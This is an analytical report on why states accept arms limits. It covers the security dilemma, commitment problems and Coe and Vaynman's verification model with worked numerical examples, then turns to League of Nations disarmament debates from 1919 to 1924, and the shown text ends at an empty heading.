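# Security Guarantees and Verification as Conditions for Arms Restraint, from the League of Nations to Frontier AI

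## What states ask for before they limit their weapons

Arms restraint is a state's choice to hold fewer or weaker weapons than it could, by treaty or on its own. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. These agreements also lapse, and by April 2026 the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers had expired without a replacement (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

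A government under pressure to disarm usually has to decide before it can tell what its rival is building. The rival may cheat by secretly keeping or building weapons it promised to give up. Even if nobody cheats, the state may end up too weak to resist an attack if the rival later changes its mind or a state outside the treaty sees an opening. Verification addresses the fear of cheating, and a security guarantee addresses the fear of weakness. Confirming that a rival has complied does not protect a state from a neighbour that never signed. Winston Churchill had this worry when he ran the British navy. Small states were buying large warships, and he feared that some diplomatic combination might one day unite those ships against Britain.

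### Promises and checks

A security guarantee (or defence guarantee) is a promise by an outside power to defend a state if someone attacks it. Strategists call it extended deterrence when the guarantor threatens to retaliate for an attack on its ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A negative security assurance is only a promise not to attack a state, or not to use nuclear weapons against it, without any commitment to defend it. Guaranteed neutrality can resemble either, because the neutral state joins no alliance and outside powers promise by treaty to respect its territory or to defend it. A power that promises only to respect the territory has agreed to stay out of it, but not to defend it. Under armed neutrality, a state joins no alliance, receives no outside promise and relies on its own forces, which makes it a poor candidate for deep arms cuts.

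Monitoring means collecting information on what a state does with its weapons or technology. Verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping its agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places this judgement at the political level, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes verification as one country's assessment of another. However, a panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations in 2007 used "verification" for both the collecting and the judging.

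Distinguishing the two helps when the evidence is in dispute. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for on-site inspections and a joint commission to discuss compliance, but it collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the commission could not resolve the charges. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study of American and Russian practice from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds that settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique, and above all on whether the parties still see arms control as a way to meet their security concerns.

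### The security dilemma

States need these promises and checks because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

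In this example, two states, A and B, would each prefer that both disarm. The table shows the value of each outcome to A. The numbers are invented, but their order follows Jervis, who takes it from the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters catch the stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10 | 0 |
| A arms | 8 | 5 |

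If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, then restraint is worth 10p to A, and arming is worth 8p + 5(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice for A only when p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If both states face the same payoffs and each thinks the other is 60 percent likely to show restraint, both arm, even though both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

Monitoring that gives A good grounds to think B complies raises p. A guarantee does not change p, but it improves the outcome in which A has disarmed and B has not. Suppose an ally's help would raise the value of that outcome to A from 0 to 4. A can then restrain itself at any p above one third. If A thinks the ally is only 50 percent likely to help, the outcome is worth 2 and the threshold rises to 60 percent. A negative assurance from B does not improve A's worst case and can raise p only as far as A believes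 B.

Security guarantees and verification can each partly replace the other. Jervis writes that if states had complete faith in collective security, a system in which members come to the aid of any victim, none would want an army. He also writes that where each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning of later ones.

The example assumes that A has no wish to cheat. If the 8 were a 12, A would do best by arming whatever B did, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassuring A would then be useless. Inspection can help if it catches A early enough for B to respond, and so can a long run of dealings in which A would lose the benefits of all the later rounds by cheating once. A guarantee to B can also help, because it reduces what A could gain by cheating.

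A guarantee that lets one state disarm may also give another a reason to keep its weapons, a side effect that the table leaves out. The guarantor may need forces that can attack whoever attacks its ally, and Jervis observes that even contented states with extensive commitments often have to behave like aggressors. He adds that a state which feels protected may rely on that protection while it works against others.

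### The commitment problem

In the table, the problem is A's uncertainty about B. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon doubts that two governments would stay stuck in a Stag Hunt, since they could talk to each other. He shows that a commitment problem can prevent a bargain even when each state understands the other's motives perfectly. Both sides would benefit from the bargain, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

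His model of a rising power uses the same two states, again with illustrative numbers. A and B dispute a territory worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Both value each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's, so holding the territory for ever is worth 10. A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and an 80 percent chance from next year, when its new weapons arrive. Each side loses 1 by fighting, and the winner keeps the whole territory.

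Fighting now is worth 6 to B, which is a 70 percent chance of 10, less the cost of the war. If B waits, A can demand 90 percent of the territory every year from next year on, because B would by then do no better by fighting. Even if A hands over the whole territory this year, waiting is worth only 1.9 to B, so B attacks. Both sides would do better with a permanent split that gave B 65 percent, which would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, compared with 6 and 2 from war. A would gladly agree to that split today, but B can't rely on it because nobody could hold A to it next year.

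A third party strong enough to enforce the deal would save the bargain, but more inspection would not, because B already has enough information. Fearon also mentions a remedy much closer to arms control. A rising state may gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, because doing so can prevent the attack. Powell (2006) traces Fearon's several kinds of commitment problem to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. If that is right, an arms limit that slows the shift can partly replace a guarantor, but B must be able to check that A observes the limit.

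Jervis also suggests splitting a deal into small steps so that each side risks little at each one. This fails when a single betrayal can be decisive. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, and would otherwise prefer to live in peace. The prospect of future dealings cannot restrain them, because the victim could not retaliate.

### What a state cannot see

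An unverifiable threat is a danger that a state can neither confirm nor rule out with the intelligence and access it has. It may be a secret weapon, an intention, or a capability that nobody has built yet.

A secret weapon has a physical location, so states can improve their odds of finding it by gaining access through better satellites and more inspectors. But the access that proves compliance may also expose secrets that an enemy can use. Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how strong the motive for secrecy can be. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not have corrected the Russian view without explaining how it planned to fight, which would have made the plan less likely to work. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, raised the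 same transparency–security trade-off in 1988, when he told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against its effect on American security. Theorists have since modeled the trade-off formally. Even with access, inspectors cannot always establish whether a state is complying. The UN panel conceded that some violations, including work on items with both civilian and military uses, may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit, and the long dispute over Iraq's weapons showed how hard it is to prove that something is absent.

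Inspectors cannot observe a state's intentions, and Jervis grants that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later, since leaders cannot bind their successors. A state can, however, behave in ways that an aggressor would find too damaging to its plans. The obvious way is to buy only defensive weapons, since a country with strong forts, fixed guns and a small army threatens hardly anyone. Yet forts can also help an aggressor. Hitler built them, and in 1936 his foreign minister expected them to change the foreign policies of Central Europe because France would no longer be able to enter German territory. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, finds that a state can reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither kind has the advantage. Outside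 those conditions, a state that worries about others' intentions needs its own forces or someone else's promise of protection.

A capability that does not exist yet cannot be photographed, and the state that might build it may not know whether it will work. States worry about breakout, a move from compliance to a usable forbidden capability before others can respond. Negotiators can limit and monitor the ingredients so that breakout would take a long time, and can agree in advance on who will respond and how. The commitment problem is also at its worst here, because the shift in power lies wholly in the future. For that reason, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the approach of superintelligent AI.

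### Purposes, and three positions on what makes restraint possible

States want different things from arms limits. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose 1961 definition Vaynman adopts, counted as arms control any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* sorts the aims by what people think causes war. Those who blame arms industries and the militarism around them seek disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward striking first seek stability, and those who blame aggressive states seek a military advantage for peaceful ones. The aim affects how much verification a government demands. When the Nixon administration negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), a complete ban would have been easier to verify, but officials who sought advantage accepted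 a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing.

One position, which France argued after 1919, is that states need security guarantees before they will accept limits on their weapons. On this view, a state that could not survive the outcome scored 0 in the table will not rely on the probability p, however good the inspectors are. The approach therefore depends on finding guarantors that states believe.

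A rival position is that good monitoring makes both trust and guarantees unnecessary. UNIDIR's handbook on verification, *Coming to Terms with Security*, takes a more moderate view, that good arrangements can significantly increase a state's confidence that giving up a weapon will improve its security. Vaynman argues more strongly that trust is unnecessary. A state won't sign an agreement if it is sure its rival will cheat, and doesn't need a formal one if it is sure its rival will show restraint. Agreements become more likely when something such as a change of leadership makes states less certain, and formerly hostile states will then take the risk only with intrusive monitoring. This is decent evidence that enemies can do without trust, but weaker evidence that they can do without protection, because both parties to her leading case, the 1987 missile treaty, kept large nuclear arsenals.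 The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American consultants wrote in 1946 on the control of atomic energy, had already warned that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments were otherwise free to exploit the technology.

The early ABM negotiations fit the sceptics' view that states limit only the weapons they do not need, so that a treaty ratifies the existing balance, but the final terms are harder to reconcile with it. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy wanted twelve missile-defence sites. Once it was clear in 1969 that Congress would not pay for them, they backed a strict limit on both sides. When the Senate seemed more willing to pay, the Defense Department pressed in 1971 for four American bases to one Soviet base. The treaty allowed two each, which by then was fewer than the department wanted and expected Congress to fund. Sceptics can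 reply that any weapon a state gave up must have been one it could spare, so their claim can be tested only against what the government was trying to build, and had the money to build, before it signed.

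## How much detection an arms limit needs

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of everything it produced. Two rivals could in principle negotiate whatever settlement building weapons would get them, and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds that the usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete. A government can prove that a factory is not making missiles by letting the other side inspect it, even though it cannot easily prove how hard it would fight. If secrecy were the only obstacle, states would allow such inspections, but they rarely do.

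Coe and Vaynman's model builds on two earlier ones. In Powell's (1993) *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, two states repeatedly decide how to divide their resources between weapons and the things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. Coe and Vaynman take from Powell the point that the cost of arming, together with the shift in power it brings, can lead a state to arm, or to fight to stop a rival from arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examined how the outcome depends on whether a rival can see the decision to arm. If the rival can see it perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment may go unseen, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal its weapons only once it has them. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

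Coe and Vaynman assume that the arming state chooses how much its rival can see, and that being seen weakens it militarily. They argue that secrecy leads to war or an arms race only when the rival cannot commit to not exploiting what inspections reveal.

### Who moves, and what each side can see

In the model, state A watches state B, which may arm. In every period they divide a prize worth 1, which stands for everything in dispute between them. Each values next period's benefits at a fraction δ of this period's, so the prize over all periods, starting with this one, is worth 1/(1 − δ).

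A moves first. It can take a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offer B a share of the prize. The costly action may be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions, support for a coup or a matching arms programme. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because they all cost something and protect A's power relative to B's. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept, and a refusal also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it then secretly decides whether to spend k on a new weapon. The effort succeeds in that period with probability λ.

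If B's effort succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B wants to bargain with its new strength. If the effort fails, B can try again, and A has a chance τ of discovering the attempt before the next round. That chance is higher when B is open than when A must rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. A never gets a false alarm, and both sides know everything else, including each other's costs and odds.

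Without a deal, B invests in weapons, since the model excludes the case where arming would not benefit B. A then either tolerates this or acts against it. B also refuses inspections, because inspectors would learn things that could help A in a war. B is not trying to hide the weapons programme, which A already assumes exists. Refusing inspections is therefore weak evidence of forbidden weapons, and American officials were wrong to interpret Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of them.

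Under a deal, B agrees not to invest and A agrees to offer B more than it otherwise would. If A catches B investing, both act as they would have without a deal.

### When a state's own intelligence is enough

In a closed deal, A checks on B only with its own intelligence. Let W be the value to B of having the new weapon, and V the value to B of being punished. The surplus, S, is what the two sides together save by avoiding the cost of arms or war. A can offer B at most V + S, because A would do better without the deal if it gave more.

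From next period on, complying is then worth δ(V + S) to B. An attempt at cheating is worth

−k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)(τV + (1 − τ)(V + S))].

B pays k and gets the weapon with probability λ. If the effort fails, A catches B with probability τ, which leaves B with V. Otherwise B goes on enjoying the deal. B complies if complying is worth at least as much as cheating, and collecting terms gives the condition for a closed deal:

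δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

The right side is B's temptation, its expected gain from arming minus the cost of the attempt. The left side is B's expected loss, the surplus multiplied by the probability that B either succeeds or is caught after failing. B loses the surplus even if it succeeds, because success is public and ends the deal.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Let δ be 0.95, so that the whole future is worth 20, and let k be 0.19. A conflict that starts before B has the weapon leaves A with 13 and B with 5, so a deal saves S = 2. The weapon would raise B's value from 5 to 13, so W − V = 8. Without a deal, A would start the conflict at once, because letting B arm in peace would be worth less than 13 to A.

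Suppose first that an effort to arm has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in any one period, so that λ = 0.1.

- Temptation: −0.19 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.57.
- Expected loss: 0.95 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) = 0.19 + 1.71τ.
- Detection needed: τ ≥ 0.38 / 1.71 = 0.22.

If B can arm faster, with λ = 0.2, the same steps give a much higher figure.

- Temptation: −0.19 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.33.
- Expected loss: 0.95 × 2 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) = 0.38 + 1.52τ.
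- Detection needed: τ ≥ 0.95 / 1.52 = 0.63.

Neither figure is close to certainty. In the slower case, B would have about a one-in-three chance of getting its weapon before A caught it, if it kept trying. B still complies because those odds do not make up for the cost, the delay and the loss of the deal.

Coe and Vaynman's first corollary is that a closed deal will occur if and only if one state's own monitoring is good enough relative to the other's temptation to cheat. A country with experienced nuclear engineers needs closer monitoring than one without, because a secret programme would probably succeed sooner. A limit of one hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads change the balance less when the other side already has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit this way than equally powerful cyber weapons because they are large and nobody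 mistakes them for civilian goods. The naval treaties between the world wars and the first Soviet–American limits on strategic missiles (SALT I) were closed deals.

### How much inspectors may see

If A's own intelligence falls short, B can make up the difference through an open deal, in which it admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports what it has. The closed-deal condition still applies, with the higher detection rate that openness brings, but B can also end this access before it starts to arm. A will notice immediately, so B gives up surprise, but A will have missed its chance to attack while its inspectors were inside.

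An open deal must therefore satisfy a second condition, which caps how much it may expose. Write X for what A would get from a war or arms race that began while B was open. In the second condition V is B's value with no deal and its gates shut, and the condition is

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

A must get at least what it could gain by exploiting the inspections, and B must get at least what it could gain by closing itself to inspection and arming. Together, these amounts cannot exceed the total value of the future. The 1 on the left is the current period's prize, which the two sides have already divided by the time B can cheat.

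In the faster version of the example, the cap is 1 + 0.95X − 0.19 + 0.95(0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 5) ≤ 20, which gives X ≤ 13.6. A conflict with a closed B is worth 13 to A, so inspections can raise this value by at most 0.6 before exceeding the cap.

Suppose A needs to detect 63 percent of failed attempts but its own intelligence would catch only 30 percent, and every further 10 points of detection shift 0.1 of the value of a conflict from B to A. B can then accept inspections up to a detection rate of 90 percent before it reaches the cap. A now needs about 67 percent rather than 63, because inspections weaken B's position if it stays unarmed and so raise its gain from arming. Any rate between 67 and 90 percent will support a deal. If every 10 points shift 0.2 instead, B can accept at most 60 percent, but A needs 73 percent. No level of inspection then satisfies both, although both would be better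 off with the limit.

Coe and Vaynman's other two corollaries generalize these possibilities. If openness exposes nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, and monitoring never has to be perfect. If openness does expose something and A's own intelligence is too weak, an open deal occurs if and only if the trade-off between transparency and security is mild enough to leave a range both sides can accept. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was such a deal.

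The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, requires inspectors to visit a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning freely available fissile material into weapons would require them to search many military bases for small-scale work that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Civilian uses add to the difficulty by varying amounts. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that a technology's dual use matters because of how it changes the information available for designing an agreement, and is not an obstacle in itself. Coe and Vaynman mention a remedy that their model leaves out, limiting the civilian version as well. Between the wars, the powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, which would have let spies check compliance without having to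 tell a tractor plant from a tank plant but would have harmed the powers' economies.

How much an inspection reveals also depends on the state being inspected. Inspectors who visit privately owned factories in a country with a free press learn little that they could not have read in a newspaper. In a country where the army owns the plants and also guards the ruler, the same visit may reveal how strong the other forces are, or which officers are disloyal.

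An outside inspector that reported only whether B had complied would in principle remove the trade-off, if A trusted it to report a violation and B trusted it to keep out A's spies. Better sensors also help by letting A see more without B's cooperation, and they may make inspectors unnecessary.

### What a guarantee can replace

Coe and Vaynman's model has no guarantor, so the following figures are this report's own illustration. They use the closed-deal example with λ = 0.2 and change only the values shown in the table.

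| | Gain from arming (W − V) | Surplus (S) | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 8 | 2 | 0.63 |
| A protector defends A | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| An ally protects B while B complies | 8 | 3 | 0.33 |
| The same promise, which B half believes | 8 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Both guarantees, fully believed | 5 | 3 | 0.08 |

A protector who will stand by A makes B's weapon less useful. If B's gain from arming falls from 8 to 5, its temptation falls from 1.33 to 0.76, and A needs to catch only a quarter of the failed attempts. A guarantee to B raises the reward for complying, provided that B loses the protection if it cheats. If the surplus S then rises from 2 to 3, the expected loss from cheating becomes 0.57 + 2.28τ, and the necessary detection rate falls to 0.33. A guarantee worth just as much to B after it cheats would change neither the surplus nor the gain from arming, and A would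 still need a detection rate of 0.63.

Protection and detection can substitute for each other only within limits. With a surplus of 2, B would comply without any monitoring if the gain from arming were 3 or less. If the gain were between 3 and 11, better protection could make up for worse detection, and the reverse. If it were above 11, B would cheat even if A caught every failed attempt, though a guarantee might still rescue the deal. With a gain of 12, for example, a conditional guarantee to B that raised the surplus to 3 would bring the required level of detection back to 0.67.

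A guarantee can also make B more willing to admit inspectors. In the version where inspectors exposed too much, B could accept a detection rate of at most 0.6, while A needed at least 0.73. Suppose B's ally would reduce A's payoff by 0.4 if A attacked B while B was complying. A would then gain that much less by exploiting what its inspectors had learned, and B could accept a rate of up to 0.8. A negative security assurance from A would not have this effect, because B's limit on detection exists when nothing holds A to such a promise.

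In practice, a guarantee to A can also give B more to gain from arming, because the forces that protect A may frighten B, as Jervis's remark about states with extensive commitments implies. Inspection can also damage a guarantee. In 1933, British ministers worried that inspectors would show France how little Britain could do to honour its promise of help.

### Perfect inspectors and slow responses

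Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection exposed nothing of military use, a deal would be possible however strongly B was tempted to arm, even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B was arming and would respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. A would be no worse off militarily, and both sides would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

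This claim is too strong. If λ = 0.3 in the example, B's temptation is −0.19 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 8 = 2.09. Its expected loss is at most 1.9, even when A catches every failed attempt, so no deal holds. The argument about equally slow responses leaves out what A would do without a deal. In this example, A would act before B had invested anything. Under a deal, A holds back, and B gets one attempt with a 30 percent chance of success.

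The proof avoids this difficulty because Coe and Vaynman assume in the online appendix that k and λ are arbitrarily small. They justify this in the article by arguing that periods should be short enough for A to react quickly. The assumption is reasonable for a battleship, which takes years to build, but it excludes the case that makes people worry about breakout. Since a period is the time A needs to look and respond, λ depends on A's speed as well as B's. If A could check and respond twice as often, λ would fall from 0.3 to about 0.16 per half-period and k to 0.095, and catching 53 percent of the failed attempts in each half-period would be enough. Mediocre inspectors who can trigger a response within a month may therefore be worth more than inspectors who see everything but report to a government that takes a year to decide.

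Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, gives another reason for doubt. In his model, states can limit their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Arming to deter an attack makes living with the status quo less valuable, which endangers the other side and leads to more arming. The resulting waste does not come from uncertainty about whether a rival wants more territory. Coe and Vaynman reply that Fearon lets each side complete a certain amount of arming before the other can react, which amounts to limiting what each can observe. Their objection is fair if the delay comes from not knowing what the other side is doing, but more inspectors will not shorten the delay if a state already knows and needs eighteen months to build a counterweapon.

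*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) examines how a state without a deal uses imperfect information about another state's nuclear programme. It waits to attack until the programme seems close to success. Because progress and discovery both depend partly on chance, it may wait too long or attack a programme that was not close. The paper also finds that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a state which expects good warning has less reason to strike early, which makes it safer for the other state to start a programme. If so, better intelligence is most useful when a deal penalises what it reveals.

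### Leads that cannot be reversed, and mistakes

A decisive and permanent lead is harder to prevent than an ordinary one, but how fast B can build the weapon still matters most. Suppose the weapon would win B almost the entire prize, raising its gain in the example from 8 to nearly 15. If λ = 0.1, A could still hold B to a deal by catching about 61 percent of failed attempts. If λ = 0.2, even perfect detection would not be enough. An arms limit may therefore still be possible for an irreversible weapon that takes a long time to build, but not for one that B could finish between two inspections, unless a guarantee or some other reward changes B's incentives.

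The model assumes that both sides know the odds and costs, so a deal that satisfies its two conditions leaves B with no reason to cheat. Neither condition therefore includes a separate term for how badly A would suffer if B succeeded. A real government has to guess how fast B can work and how much B wants the weapon. If it thinks λ is 0.1 when the true figure is 0.2, it may sign a deal that B will break. That mistake would be damaging even if A could later undo B's lead. If A could not undo it, a cautious government would want a wide margin above the calculated minimum, and a wider margin is more likely to reach the cap on exposure.

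A could also wrongly accuse a compliant B. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain, since B might be punished even if it complied. If every alarm ended the deal, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per period would end an honest deal after 20 periods on average. Governments can investigate an alarm before they act on it, but that takes time, and delay raises λ.

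### Domestic politics and other states

Many writers on arms control see domestic politics as the main obstacle, because hawks in government demand more verification than the other side will accept. Coe and Vaynman argue that these domestic disputes are hard to settle only because intrusive inspection is dangerous. If it were harmless, both countries could adopt whatever level of monitoring satisfied the most suspicious faction. They add that officials who want military superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest cost, so wanting superiority does not by itself rule out a deal.

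The answer deals well with disputes over detection. It deals less well with officials or firms who profit from a weapons programme, because the model treats the cost of arms as a loss to the whole state, while some of the people who decide may earn income from it. The point about superiority also holds only if the rival is willing to give up its own chance of parity, which the Soviet Union did not do in the ABM negotiations.

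A more serious gap is that only one state can arm in the model. Coe and Vaynman extend it to let both sides arm and inspect each other. They find the same kind of result, and also that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent an open deal. The surplus must now be large enough to reward two states for complying. If both have the temptation from the slower example and the surplus stays at 2, each must face a detection rate of 0.56, compared with 0.22 when only one could arm. If the deal also saves twice as much, the required rate returns to 0.22, because it depends on the surplus available for each state that could cheat.

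The analysis covers only two states. If the same arithmetic applied to more, a third state would raise the required detection rate to 0.89 with the surplus still at 2, and with a fourth no rate would be high enough. Adding states would normally increase the savings too, so these figures describe an unfavourable case. An outside state, C, that never signs causes a different problem. B may want the weapon because of C, so its gain from arming does not depend only on what A does, and secrets that B reveals to A's inspectors may reach C. A guarantee against C could then protect B from a threat that A's compliance cannot remove.

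### How far the evidence supports the model

Coe and Vaynman test their predictions on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. They report that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries, and infer that the trade-off probably caused a substantial part of all failures to control arms. The 40 percent measures the size of the rivalries they examined, not how much of that spending a milder trade-off would have prevented, and a few very expensive races can account for most of such a total.

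They chose settings that vary in period, weapons and kind of state, which makes a coincidence less likely, but they did not draw a random sample. The model also gives no way to measure τ or the temptation to cheat in a real negotiation, so they use what officials wrote and said to infer whether governments thought monitoring was good enough and inspections too revealing. That evidence is useful because the model concerns what governments believed, but it can mislead when officials cite secrecy to avoid a limit they dislike for other reasons. The strongest comparisons are those where the weapon and the parties stayed roughly the same while the means of monitoring changed. For example, satellites improved what each side could see for itself between the failed 1964 proposal to freeze strategic missiles and SALT I.

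## Security before disarmament, 1919–1934

At the Paris peace conference of 1919, the French delegates wanted to permanently occupy the Rhineland, the part of Germany nearest to France. Germany had invaded France twice since 1870, and troops on the Rhine could stop a third invasion before it reached French soil. Britain and the United States objected, and offered instead to support France if Germany attacked it without provocation. France accepted this promise in place of a permanent occupation, but kept a temporary occupation and a ban on German troops and forts in the area.

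Britain and the United States signed their guarantees to France on the same day as the Treaty of Versailles. The US Senate failed to ratify either the peace treaty or the American guarantee, and Britain, whose promise depended on the American one, withdrew too. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, considers this failure crucial to later French policy. France had given up soldiers on the ground in return for a commitment that a foreign legislature could refuse. Until late 1932, its governments made new guarantees a condition of reducing their forces.

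The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks, military aircraft and heavy guns. The preamble to those clauses described German disarmament as a way to make a general limitation of arms possible, and Miller (1925), in *The Geneva Protocol*, reads it as a first step towards disarmament by everyone else. German ministers could cite the preamble when they asked for equality. Under Article 8 of the Covenant, the founding charter of the League of Nations, members were to reduce their arms to the lowest point consistent with national safety and with enforcing international obligations together, which French ministers could cite when they asked for security before disarmament.

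### The League adopts the French condition

In September 1922 the League's Assembly accepted the French argument as a principle. Resolution XIV declared that many governments could not seriously reduce their arms without a satisfactory guarantee of their safety. The guarantee would be a defensive agreement, open to all countries, to provide immediate help under a plan made in advance. In principle, members would have to help only countries in their own part of the world. A general treaty would come with a general reduction in arms, while states that made only partial treaties would reduce their arms in proportion to the protection they gained.

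The delegates disagreed about whether arms reduction or the security guarantee should come first. Levermore (1922), in *Reduction of Armaments and a Treaty of Guarantee with Regional Agreements*, reports that Lord Robert Cecil, who had drafted the original proposals, wanted reduction first, while Henry de Jouvenel of France wanted the guarantee first. Under their compromise, states had to consent to a reduction, but not complete it, before the guarantee took effect. Cecil's proposals had also called for effective machinery to ensure that reductions happened and lasted, but the Assembly left this for later.

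A League commission of politicians, soldiers, economists, employers and workers turned the resolution into a Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance. Under the text in the League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923), each state would tell the Council, the League's executive body, how far it could reduce its forces given the protection on offer. The Council would then propose a general plan, which governments would have two years to carry out once they had approved it. From then on, every member would have to help any other that had made its reductions and came under attack. A state that kept forbidden weapons would lose its protection.

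When fighting broke out, the Council would have four days to decide who the aggressor was, without counting the votes of the states at war. It could then impose economic sanctions, arrange money and transport, ask for troops and appoint a commander. No member would have to fight on another continent. Members could also make smaller defence agreements with each other and act on them before the Council had ruled.

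Verification was much weaker. Members would give the League's delegates any information the Council requested about their arms, but the commission's text gave nobody a right to search for what a government had left out. Any member that thought another had exceeded its limit could complain.

### Why the large powers refused

Eighteen governments, including small states such as Estonia, approved the draft in principle. The replies in the League of Nations' *Treaty of Mutual Assistance* show why it still failed. Ramsay MacDonald's British government wrote in July 1924 that the treaty's guarantees had to be good enough to justify a state in reducing its arms, and that its obligations had to be ones states could conscientiously accept. It thought the draft met neither condition.

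On the first test, the British doubted that the Council could agree unanimously within four days on who the aggressor was, especially since the League's experts had found no satisfactory definition of aggression. Military help would work only if it was planned in advance, but planners could rarely prepare for a war in which any member might be the enemy. Governments would also hesitate to put troops under a foreign commander, and each state the Council called on would have to agree to its own part.

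A hypothetical calculation shows how much unanimity matters. The Council then had ten members, so if one was at war, the other nine would have to agree. If each was 95 percent likely to vote against the real aggressor and decided independently, all nine would do so only 63 percent of the time. In the earlier example of states A and B, an ally's certain help reduced the trust that A needed in B from 71 percent to 33 percent. Help with a 63 percent chance of arriving would reduce it only to 55 percent.

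On the second test, the British naval staff believed that Britain would need more ships to carry out its new duties, so a treaty meant to reduce arms would increase them. The British government also feared that the smaller defence agreements would revive the rival alliances of 1914. It did not want the Council, which until then could only advise or recommend, to direct military operations.

It would have been hard to satisfy both objections at once, because automatic obligations and advance plans would have brought help faster and more reliably but also committed Britain to wars whose causes it had not yet judged. Canada supported the British position and thought it hopeless to expect Canadians to promise specific action in circumstances that nobody could define. Australia pointed out that it occupied a whole continent, so the rule about continents would not require it to help anyone or anyone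 to help it. The United States was not a League member and said its constitution was also an obstacle.

The German government, also outside the League, forwarded and endorsed a memorandum by eight experts. The experts argued that deciding who had started a war was a task for historians with access to the records, and that a single friend of the aggressor on the Council could block any decision. They also warned that if Germany joined, it would have to let foreign armies cross its territory, which would give their enemy an excuse to attack a country that could hardly defend itself. Help against a strong military power, they added, would be impossible until armaments were less unequal. This reversed the French order, since Germany held that the strong had to reduce their forces before the guarantee could protect the weak.

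Viscount Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, warned the House of Lords that month that rejecting the draft left the problem unsolved. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he thought France was secure for the moment but anxious about a larger German population that would eventually recover its strength. He compared France to Germany in 1914, which he believed had feared the future while its neighbours feared the present. He was describing the commitment problem of a power that expects to lose its lead. Grey understood why France wanted alliances and a weak Germany, but he thought the policy would fail because nobody could keep a great nation disarmed for ever.

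He suggested that Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Belgium should promise to join forces, at full strength, against any of them that refused to take a dispute to the League. They would then begin to reduce or limit their arms. The refusal would identify the aggressor, so nobody would need to settle who was right in the dispute.

### The Geneva Protocol and Locarno

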